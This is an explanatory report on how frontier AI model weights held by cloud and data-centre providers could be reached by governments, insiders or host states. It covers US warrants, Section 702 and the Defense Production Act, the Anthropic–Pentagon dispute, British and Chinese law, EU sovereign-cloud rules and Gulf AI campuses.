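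Sources disagree about which large language model was the first to operate inside classified systems. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, it was Claude. GPT-4 was on a classified cloud six months earlier, but it was still waiting for approval. ChatGPT is also available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, but Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes its approval there as covering only unclassified work.

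The arrangements put different organisations in charge of the weights. Microsoft, which had a licence for OpenAI's models, ran them for the government in its own clouds. The Los Alamos machine is a government computing resource shared by the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, so no cloud provider is in charge of the weights there.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, keeps more control with the lab. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety software around them, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part. OpenAI adopted these terms to stop the military from using its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The terms probably also help protect the weights,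 because the military doesn't receive copies to install on its own equipment in the field. OpenAI's announcement doesn't discuss theft of the weights or who else could reach them.

A lab can fall out with a customer that also controls access to the building, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two went to court. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude and expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

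Moving the work to another model doesn't by itself delete Claude's weights from the classified machines. To confirm that no copy remained, Anthropic would presumably need cleared employees on site or assurance from the company that runs the system. Neither is easy to get from a customer that is trying to cut all ties. There is no report that anyone kept a copy improperly.

### What a lab could copy

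A lab could write several of these measures into its contract with the provider, including a separate network and a dedicated building, which RAND and the SL5 draft already suggest. The contract could also follow the Pentagon's new escort rules by requiring that whoever supervises a repair understands it and that the log records every command. The lab should receive that log, because Microsoft's customers might have noticed the engineers in China if they had seen who wrote the commands. The lab could also ask the provider to disclose where its maintenance staff work, a question the Defense Department apparently did not press.

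Government vetting is harder for a lab to copy. A private investigator can check a technician's debts and former employers but can't search intelligence files. A lab also can't easily insist on American staff, because US law generally forbids employers to reject legal workers for their citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. Theft of trade secrets is a crime, but a lab has to detect the theft and persuade prosecutors to act.

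A lab also has less power than a government over a provider that breaks the rules. Hegseth could publicly rebuke Microsoft, and Congress could change the law. A lab can sue or switch providers, but switching is slow when the lab needs tens of thousands of accelerators that other companies also want.

The government's arrangements may not scale to the amount of computing a frontier lab needs. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and accelerator chips, which is few by a frontier lab's standards. The CIA's original contract with Amazon was worth up to $600 million over a decade, while Anthropic pays SpaceX about twice that every month for one data centre. Microsoft considered American staff too expensive for the Pentagon's unclassified cloud, so a provider would probably object even more strongly to getting security clearances for everyone who maintains the machines that serve Claude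 or ChatGPT.

Like an SL5 site, an air-gapped region also can't serve the public. A lab could train and test a new model in one, but the strict rules would protect the model only until its release.

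## Can a government force a provider to hand over weights?

A US court can probably make a cloud provider hand over weights that the provider can read, and can forbid it to tell the lab. There is no public record of any government obtaining a frontier model this way. These powers exist to collect evidence or foreign intelligence, so an agency can't lawfully use them just because it wants a good model. It is much less clear whether a government can make a provider break its own protections, so whether it can get the weights depends heavily on who holds the encryption key.

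The table gives approximate answers for orders served on a provider. Most of these answers are based on the wording of laws written for other kinds of data, because there seems to be no published ruling about weights.

| US power | Could it reach an American lab's weights? | Does the lab have to be told? | Must the provider break its own protections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Yes, as evidence of a crime | No | Unsettled |
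| Subpoena | Perhaps | Usually | Unlikely |
| National security letter | No | No | No |
| Section 702 directive | Almost certainly not, though a foreign lab's might be reachable | No | Unclear |

### Warrants, subpoenas and letters

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US law on data that companies hold for their customers. It covers, among others, providers of a "remote computing service", which the law firm Alston & Bird explains as computer storage or processing offered to the public. A company that rents out computers easily fits that description.

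The Act protects the contents of communications that such a provider holds for a customer. US law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of data over a network, so the term can include even a transfer of weights. The Act's text, which the law firm Combs Waterkotte reproduces, covers data the customer sent electronically and data that a computer produced by processing it. Weights that a lab uploads fall in the first category. Weights trained on the provider's machines fall in the second, because those machines produce them from code and data the lab sent.

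This protection depends on the provider holding the data only to store or process it. A provider that just rents out machines meets this condition, but a company that runs the model as its own service, or has a licence to use it, may not. If it doesn't, investigators might be able to demand the weights with an ordinary subpoena, as they would any other business record.

To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that the weights are probably evidence of a crime, for instance because the lab trained its model on stolen trade secrets. They don't have to notify the lab, but the provider normally may unless a judge forbids it. The Act also lets investigators subpoena stored files if they notify the customer first, although a court can let them delay the notice. Since a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, investigators have normally sought a warrant for contents.

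The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls wherever the data is stored. It ended a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails kept in Ireland. Storing weights in an American provider's Dublin data centre therefore doesn't put them beyond a US warrant, which is one reason European governments want sovereign clouds. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from US providers, but those agreements cannot require providers to be able to decrypt the data.

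National security letters are a much smaller worry. The FBI can issue them without a judge's approval and usually forbids the recipient to disclose them, but they cover only basic records such as a customer's name, length of service and billing. The FBI could use one to learn how much computing a lab rents, but not to obtain its model weights.

### Section 702 and the companies it covers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The government estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy news site anoni.net.

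US agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, including American companies, so they could not target OpenAI or Anthropic to get their weights. A French lab that rented machines from Amazon would not have this protection. Agencies identify targets by details such as email addresses. This suits collecting messages better than terabytes of weights, but it probably covers files stored in the cloud too. The agencies would also need a foreign intelligence purpose, which a leading foreign model with military uses might provide.

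The law has always covered hyperscalers, because its definition of a provider, published on GovInfo, includes remote computing services. In April 2024 Congress added other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, after a court ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, was not a provider. The current definition excludes businesses that mainly serve as lodging, homes, community facilities or restaurants, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

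The wider definition matters most for a company that houses and maintains servers but sells no cloud service. The partners that Anthropic plans to use for its own data centres might now fall under it. A directive to them would still have to target foreigners, such as Claude's overseas users, and could not target Anthropic.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing directives stay in force until they expire, and providers who obey them keep their legal immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Providers can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but they have little reason to. Refusing a valid directive can cost $250,000 a day or more, according to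 the Brennan Center, an advocacy group.

If Congress doesn't renew the law, agencies will generally need an order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An American lab is unlikely to be either. Congress is mainly debating whether to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not change what providers hand over. One Senate bill would also narrow the definition of a provider.

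### Can a court make a provider write new software?

The nearest US precedents come from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, recounts that a New York magistrate judge refused to order Apple's help, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. In a California case, a judge ordered Apple to help, but the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone. No higher court settled the question.

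If a provider's administrators could already copy a customer's memory with a standard command, the provider would have a weaker case than Apple did, because the court would be asking for routine work. Amazon could object more strongly for its Nitro machines, where it claims to have no such command and would have to write, sign and install new software. A protection meant to stop rogue employees may also give the company a legal argument. Section 702 is harder to assess because it requires whatever assistance the collection needs, and the rulings on what that includes are mostly secret.

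### When the government goes to the lab

The Pentagon put pressure directly on Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its contractual restrictions or be designated a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

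The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein explains that it lets the president put defence orders at the front of the queue, which is routine, and also make companies accept contracts and allocate their goods, which is largely untested. He considers two possible demands:

- **Claude without the contractual restrictions.** The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government.
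- **A retrained Claude without its built-in safeguards.** This looks more like a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand, and might also raise free speech objections.

Hegseth did not ask Anthropic for a copy of the weights. If he had, Anthropic could have argued that it sells access to Claude, not the weights. Regulations under the Act normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. That argument would be harder for a lab that already licenses its weights to a partner.

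The Pentagon didn't need its own copy of the weights because a government version of Claude was already running on partners' platforms. The court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions. Once a model runs on machines that a lab doesn't control, a government with enough influence over the host may be able to ignore the lab's terms without taking the weights.

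Anthropic refused, and the government stopped doing business with it instead of compelling it. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have Pentagon contracts, so the ban appeared to stop them from hosting Claude. In August the district court ruled that the ban exceeded Hegseth's authority and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law a month later. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises that ruling as finding that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution.

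Neither case decided whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to comply, and the Act may soon lapse. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended it only to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the resulting stopgap law took effect in early September and runs to the same date.

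Anthropic knew about the threat, so it was able to refuse publicly and go to court. A lab whose provider receives a secret order can do neither, and the provider has much less at stake in protecting the model. Rozenshtein also points out that a credible threat may be enough without an order. This applies to providers too, since the government is one of their largest customers.

### Britain and China

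British law deals more directly with a provider's protections. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal that it exists. The authorities still need a separate warrant to obtain any data.

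In early 2025, Britain reportedly gave Apple a notice demanding access to iCloud data that Apple had encrypted so that only users could read it. Apple withdrew that type of encryption for British users and challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported that Britain had issued a new notice covering only British users.

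The Act defines communications to include data of any description, so its wording could cover weights. A cloud provider need only remove protection applied by the provider or on its behalf. It would have such protection to remove if its key service encrypted the weights, but not if the lab encrypted them before uploading and kept the key.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is far more general. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. The law doesn't list types of data or require a judge's approval. Some scholars read the duty narrowly, because it applies "in accordance with the law" and other provisions protect people's rights. But a Chinese provider would have few practical ways to refuse, and a lab would probably never learn of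 the request. A lab that rents from a Chinese provider should assume that the state can read whatever the provider can.

### One secret order, with and without the key

Suppose the FBI suspects that a lab trained its model on stolen trade secrets. The FBI serves a warrant on the cloud provider that stores the weights, and a judge forbids the provider from telling the lab.

If the lab keeps the key elsewhere, the provider can comply in full by handing over a copy of the encrypted files, which the FBI can't read. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes the same limit for encrypted messages, where a provider can still give up account details and connection records. To read the weights, the FBI must either ask the lab for the key, which reveals the request to the lab and lets it object, or ask the provider for more help.

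The second option becomes realistic when the lab runs the model on the provider's machines, because the weights are then readable in memory and an administrator may be able to copy them. A court would have to decide whether it could order the provider to do so. If the lab uses Intel's or AMD's protected hardware together with Nvidia's, the provider might have to physically attack its own server to get the weights, which would be a much more unusual order.

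If the provider holds both the files and the key, it can decrypt the weights and hand over a working model without writing new software or touching a running machine. The key service may log the decryption, but the provider runs the log. The lab might not learn of the order until any ban on disclosure expires, if it learns of it at all.

### Is access by a lab's own government theft?

Some people would say that a government clearly isn't an attacker when it legally compels a provider to hand over weights. An agency with a valid warrant has persuaded a judge, and legislators can change the law if they dislike the result. METR's definition of weight security refers to "unauthorized actors", which arguably excludes an agency acting under a court order. Labs also depend on their government to vet staff and catch spies, although RAND warns that its analysis fits less well where a state has a history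 of using such powers against its own citizens. A system designed to defeat warrants could also hide a lab's own wrongdoing.

The opposing argument is that if a provider can decrypt weights for a judge, an intruder with the right account, a bribed engineer or another government can use the same ability. This has happened with wiretaps. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful interception feature in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into US telecoms companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. The government's copy of the weights could also leak. Hacking tools that leaked from the National Security Agency were later used in the 2017 WannaCry attack, and a leaked model couldn't be recalled either.

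The evidence for the second argument is strong, but it concerns where access should sit, not whether the government is entitled to any. A lab can accept that its government may demand the weights and still make sure that only the lab can hand them over in readable form. The government would then have to serve the order on the lab, which could challenge it in court. But investigators could no longer obtain readable weights without alerting the lab they suspect, and a dishonest lab might destroy the evidence first.

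## How do sovereign cloud rules try to exclude a foreign provider?

Three American companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and all three must obey American courts. Sovereign cloud rules try to put someone else in charge of the service, so that American courts have no power over anyone who holds the data. The strictest rules probably do this well. They give less protection against the American company that still writes the software, and a European government could get access to the weights instead. No frontier developer has publicly said that it keeps its best weights under such rules.

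### Schrems II and data in the clear

In July 2020, in a ruling known as Schrems II, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. The court found that US surveillance programmes, including those under Section 702, went further than EU law allows, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them. Companies could still send data under standard contracts, but they had to check whether US law undermined the contract and add protections if it did.

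The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, then advised on which protections would be enough. Its final recommendations, from June 2021, accept strong encryption when a company only stores data with a foreign cloud provider and keeps the keys from that provider. If the provider has to process the data in readable form and the foreign state's powers go too far, the Board could not think of an effective technical measure.

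A lab's weights fall under both cases, since the lab can keep the stored copy encrypted but has to decrypt it to run the model. The recommendations concern personal data, so they don't bind a lab protecting its own trade secrets, but the same reasoning applies. The Board wrote them before accelerators with a protected mode were on sale. Hardware that fully shut out the provider might satisfy the Board, but current chips don't fully shut it out.

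In 2023 the European Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield, so companies can again send personal data to certified American firms. The Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) argues that this doesn't resolve the concerns about American providers, because they are still subject to laws that mandate access to data and a foreign decision could cut off their service.

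### What the providers said under oath

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data from UGAP, which buys for schools and town halls. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's representatives as adding, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

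This was an accurate description of the CLOUD Act. It attracted attention because Microsoft had been selling storage within Europe as a safeguard.

In May 2026 an inquiry in the lower house questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS together. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the exchange. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether they would have to hand over French data once a US judge had upheld the demand and they had no appeals left:

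- Microsoft said that it contests every request in court and has never handed over data from a European public administration. It mentioned one case involving a private company in the past three years.
- AWS said that the question hadn't come up, because it had never given the US government data belonging to a business or government outside the United States. It added that it can't supply data it has no technical means of reaching.
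- Google said that it obeys judges in every country where it operates, even if the material it hands over is unusable.

Microsoft and AWS did not answer yes or no, which Chatelain took to mean yes. The low numbers suggest that such orders rarely reach companies' data, but they are weak evidence about a frontier model, which would be an unusually attractive target. The numbers may also be incomplete. AWS said its reports include secret requests, while Google said US law lets it publish only broad ranges for foreign intelligence orders, such as 0 to 500. The committee's chairman, Philippe Latombe, did not see how a company could give exact totals.

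### France's ownership test

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that are fit for sensitive data. Since 2022 the qualification's rules have covered ownership and law as well as technical security. The provider must have its head office in the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the company, and together such shareholders may hold no more than 39 per cent. The provider must store the data and administer the service within the EU, and a supplier based outside the EU must have no means of obtaining customers' data.

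These rules address management and foreign governments much more directly than the security standards for AI data centres do. An American hyperscaler can't qualify, however good its security is. Google told the inquiry that it had accepted this because its nationality and capital are American.

The test doesn't fully rule out American jurisdiction, because a European company that does enough business in the United States can still come under it. But an American court would have trouble ordering Google to produce files from a company in which Google owns a small stake and has no vote.

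### The European schemes

The EU has tried for years to agree on a common version through EUCS, a certification scheme for cloud services that its cybersecurity agency has been drafting. Early drafts set conditions like France's for the highest certification level, but some member states and much of the industry objected, and a 2024 draft dropped them. The scheme still isn't in force. The Commission now says cybersecurity certificates are not suited to questions of foreign control and proposes to address those separately while work on EUCS resumes.

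The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which the Commission published for its own purchases, gives providers an overall score and an assurance level, the highest of which is "full sovereignty". According to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework Explained* (2026), the score is based on 48 criteria in eight categories, from legal jurisdiction to environmental sustainability. A lab would learn more from the results on jurisdiction and operations than from the total, because environmental sustainability counts toward the total but doesn't protect against a court order.

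The European Commission presented the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would apply to cloud services that public bodies buy. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four levels, and the table gives the most relevant conditions.

| Level | Provider under foreign control | Staff | Foreign software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, unless its home country makes it report unexploited software flaws to the state | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No specific limits |
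| 2 | Allowed if it shows that its safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | Based in the EU | Allowed, with remote features blocked, code audits and a plan for replacing it |
| 3 | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved its home country | EU citizens | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Excluded | EU citizens | The provider must show that no foreign company controls the software's development or maintenance |

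The level 1 condition seems to be aimed at China, which has required such reports since 2021. American companies could meet it. The level 3 exception depends partly on whether the EU has judged the country's data protection adequate, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The United States has such a decision for certified companies. But Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) lists another condition that the United States would struggle to meet, that the country can't compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services. Google confirmed to the French inquiry that an International Criminal Court judge under US sanctions could not open a Gmail account.

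The proposal would do little for a lab directly. Its definition of customer data is broad enough to include weights that a customer uploads or trains, but the customer has to be a public body. A private lab that rents machines would benefit only if the provider offered it the same service. If a ministry bought a service that included a lab's model, the ministry's questions would count as customer data, but the weights probably wouldn't.

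The proposal is still before the European Parliament and the member states, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reported in November.

### A French company running American software

Two French ventures offer American cloud technology under French control. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software. Microsoft owns no part of it, and Bleu's machines have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Bleu had not obtained SecNumCloud qualification when the inquiry met in May 2026. S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's software and received a three-year qualification in December 2025. Google holds 5 per cent of S3NS and has a board observer with no vote or veto.

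Google's staff therefore have no access to S3NS's machines, and Google's managers can't order anyone to give it to them. What remains is the software, which Google keeps changing. Google's representative described how updates arrive:

1. Google places an update or a new service on a secure server that acts as a quarantine zone.
2. Thales's engineers, who have access to Google's code, examine it.
3. Thales alone decides whether and when to install it. Google doesn't see what happens after it delivers the update.

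A hostile update, whether Google's managers or an American agency wanted it, would have to get past those engineers. Their review is a real obstacle, but they are checking a continuous stream of changes to a very large body of code that they didn't write. They also have little time, because attackers exploit new flaws quickly. Chatelain said that ANSSI estimates this takes about five days on average, and that other experts had told the inquiry 24 hours. Reviewing an urgent fix more carefully leaves Thales's customers running software with a known flaw for longer.

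Refusing updates works only for a while. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. Microsoft's technology chief in France thought that a system without updates would take a year or more to become seriously risky, because attackers usually need to combine several weaknesses. This estimate sounds optimistic next to ANSSI's five days, but the two figures measure different things, since a single flaw may be exploitable long before the whole system is unsafe.

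### An American company's European branch

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with the first data centres in Germany. It is physically separate from AWS's other regions, and only European staff handle daily operations. They hold a complete copy of the source code, so they could keep the service running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. AWS also promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends any service.

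This protects against access by an engineer in Seattle and against a sudden cut-off, but Amazon still owns the company. AWS says that its statutes and structure put German and European law first. It is unclear whether that would hold if an American court ordered Amazon to produce data, and nobody seems to have tested it. Latombe asked AWS for a written explanation to rule out "souverain-washing", and Chatelain pointed out that the staff sign their employment contracts with AWS. Under the Commission's proposal, the service could reach only level 2 unless the Commission approved the United States for level 3.

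### Customer-held keys

Under this arrangement, the customer uses the ordinary cloud but keeps the encryption keys. Microsoft told the inquiry that it can't supply data if the keys are in the customer's own vault. By default, though, AWS manages the keys, and neither AWS nor Microsoft could say what share of customers hold their own keys.

The table compares the three arrangements for a lab that wants to keep its weights from the American company and the US government. The ratings are approximate.

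| Arrangement | Intruder | Rogue employee | American company's management | US government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local company with American software (Bleu, S3NS) | Some protection, from the separate network | Shuts out the American company's staff but not local staff | Strong, except through updates | Strong, except through updates |
| Separate European branch (AWS) | Some protection, from the separate network | Shuts out staff abroad but not AWS's European staff | Weak | Untested |
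| Lab's own keys, stored weights | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Lab's own keys, running model | Weak without protected hardware | Weak without protected hardware | Weak without protected hardware | Weak without protected hardware |

A lab could combine these, for example by keeping its own keys and running the model on protected chips at S3NS. The lab would still depend on a foreign chip maker such as Nvidia, and the criteria in the Commission's proposal don't cover hardware.

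### Too strict or not strict enough?

American companies and their allies say that such rules are protectionism. Peters (2026) makes this argument on behalf of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. The charge has some basis, because an ownership test excludes American services however secure they are, and the Commission openly wants to strengthen European suppliers, whose share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. But a rule about legal compulsion has to consider nationality at some point, because nationality determines which courts a company must obey.

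A more practical objection is the money and time that compliance takes. Google's representative told the French inquiry that S3NS needed five years to produce a working service, and that around thirty of its services had qualified. A committee of the French Sénat narrowed a bill on hosting public data partly because it could cause some local authorities financial and technical difficulties. AWS argues that most organisations' systems still run on older equipment that is often less secure than any large cloud, so making it harder to move to the cloud may leave them worse protected against criminals. This argument is weaker for a frontier lab, which already has a large security team.

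Google says that Europe shouldn't have to choose between the best technology and independence, and that S3NS offers both. Google has a commercial reason to say so, since S3NS is the only qualified service that runs a hyperscaler's technology and Google, by its own account, has very little public-sector business in France to lose.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, make the opposite complaint, that the Commission's rules are too weak to change much. They estimate that about 70 per cent of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, and they object that level 2 leaves room for American companies' "sovereign" services. The Commission's draft bars foreign companies from training AI on data generated by using the service, but it doesn't clearly extend the ban to everything customers store there. That would be a serious gap for a lab whose host builds competing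 models.

### Have any frontier weights moved?

Google itself may be the nearest case. Its representative said in May that Thales would add all of Google Cloud's AI services to S3NS before the end of 2026. If those include the Gemini models, Google's weights will be on machines that another company controls, as Anthropic's are in Google's data centres. The representative acknowledged that Google had already taken a risk by giving its technology and know-how to what is in effect a new competitor.

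OpenAI has a similar plan in Germany. In September 2025, it and the software company SAP announced that OpenAI's models would be available to the German public sector starting in 2026 through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's technology. Neither plan covers the machines on which a lab trains its models or serves most of its customers. Google and Microsoft also sell versions of their clouds that run AI with no outside connection. These are installed in the customer's own building, so the owner of the weights has to trust the customer as well.

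For an American lab, using a European sovereign host would replace one set of provider-side attackers with another. The French state is Thales's largest shareholder, and EU rules adopted in 2023 let authorities in one member state order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored. The American government would keep its power over the lab itself. Nine days after the Commission presented its proposal, a leading American model suddenly became unavailable, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones.

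A European lab has a better reason to use a sovereign cloud, because its home government already has power over it and the rules would remove a foreign government's power. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can't realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace but can control where models run. Mistral, the best-known French developer, nonetheless offers models through Microsoft and AWS. Some of its weights are public, so hosting those abroad reveals nothing, but the rules would matter for any weights it keeps secret.

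## What changes when the data centre stands in another country?

A government can do more to a data centre on its own soil than to one abroad. It can send officers into the building, give orders to the staff and cut off the electricity. This matters most in the Gulf, where companies with close ties to the Emirati and Saudi governments are building some of the world's largest AI sites. American companies are due to operate the best known of them, which limits what its Emirati owner can reach. But published US export rules contain very few requirements for protecting weights there. Iranian drones have caused the known damage so far. They interrupted services, but nobody has reported that they exposed any weights.

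### What a host government can do

The host country's government has police in the same city as the data centre, while a distant government usually has to work through the provider's lawyers. The table rates the risk that someone copies the weights separately from the risk that the service stops, and the ratings are approximate.

| What the host could do | Danger of theft | Danger to the service |
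|---|---|---|
| Send police or soldiers into the building | High for a running model, low for encrypted files | High |
| Secretly order local staff to help | High if they can reach the machines | Low |
| Cut off electricity, water or network links | Low | High |
| Withdraw the operator's licence or nationalise it | Depends on whether the lab can wipe the machines first | High |
| Fail to defend the site | Low from bombing, higher if troops occupy it | High |

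A secret order to a local employee is probably the worst of these for the weights, because the lab may never find out. Local employees live under the host country's laws, and a company in Seattle can do little to protect one who refuses. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had almost 1,000 people of 40 nationalities in the United Arab Emirates, nearly 100 of them engineers. It did not say which of them could reach the machines that run AI models.

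An open raid is less likely. RAND scored military takeovers low because it expected severe retaliation, and a Gulf state that seized an American-run site would risk losing its supply of American chips. If the lab kept its encryption key at home, soldiers could get readable weights only from machines that were running the model. The lab could try to wipe the machines remotely, but only if it had some warning and the network link still worked.

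The host country might not need to copy the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that less democratic states with large data centres could "expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside for their own ends. He ranks these states third among four groups of possible abusers of AI, behind China and the democracies that lead in AI but ahead of AI companies. He worries less about them partly because running a frontier model doesn't let a country build a better one. That reason weakens as models do more of the AI research themselves.

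### Who controls Stargate UAE and Humain?

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would be able to draw 5 gigawatts of electrical power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that capacity. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) names the Emirati AI company G42 as the builder of Stargate UAE and OpenAI and Oracle as its operators. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

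Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At Stargate UAE, one person therefore combines two of the four provider-side attackers, the landlord's management and a state. The American operators can keep G42's employees away from the machines, but G42 constructs the building that houses the machines.

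Whoever builds a data centre has opportunities to attack it that a visitor lacks. IAPS lists two relevant but neglected types of attack. In one, the attacker tampers with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. In the other, the attacker measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. There is no public evidence that G42 has tried either.

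The campus would probably also depend heavily on the state's utilities. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus, at full size, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. On 17 November, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as "supposed to be live this year".

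Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 it announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and to develop data centres with xAI, including one of 500 megawatts, according to KFGO. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. Humain said it was on schedule despite the war with Iran. The division of control is less clear than at Stargate UAE, because "jointly develop" in Humain's public plans could mean that xAI runs the machines, that Humain does, or that they share the work.

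### Are frontier weights already in the Gulf?

Copies of some OpenAI and Anthropic models have almost certainly been in the UAE, although no lab seems to have announced it. Microsoft wrote that it was using its accelerators there to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It did not name the models, which may not have been the developers' best.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* doesn't mention where the company will keep its weights, but says the site could provide computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, an area with up to half the world's population. The partners' press release, which DC Post MEA's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* reprints, promises "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers to users from nearby. Serving users from the site would put weights in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI could serve everyone from elsewhere and use the site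 for something else.

None of these documents mentions training frontier models there. This matters because a site that only serves users needs just the finished models a lab chooses to send. A training site would also hold unreleased weights, the code that produces them and the researchers' experiments, which would put the host close to much of the lab's knowledge as well as its products.

### What the US asks for in return for chips

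The US government controls the export of advanced AI chips, so it can set conditions for the data centres that receive them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Humain's allowance was about 6 per cent of the chips it hoped to buy.

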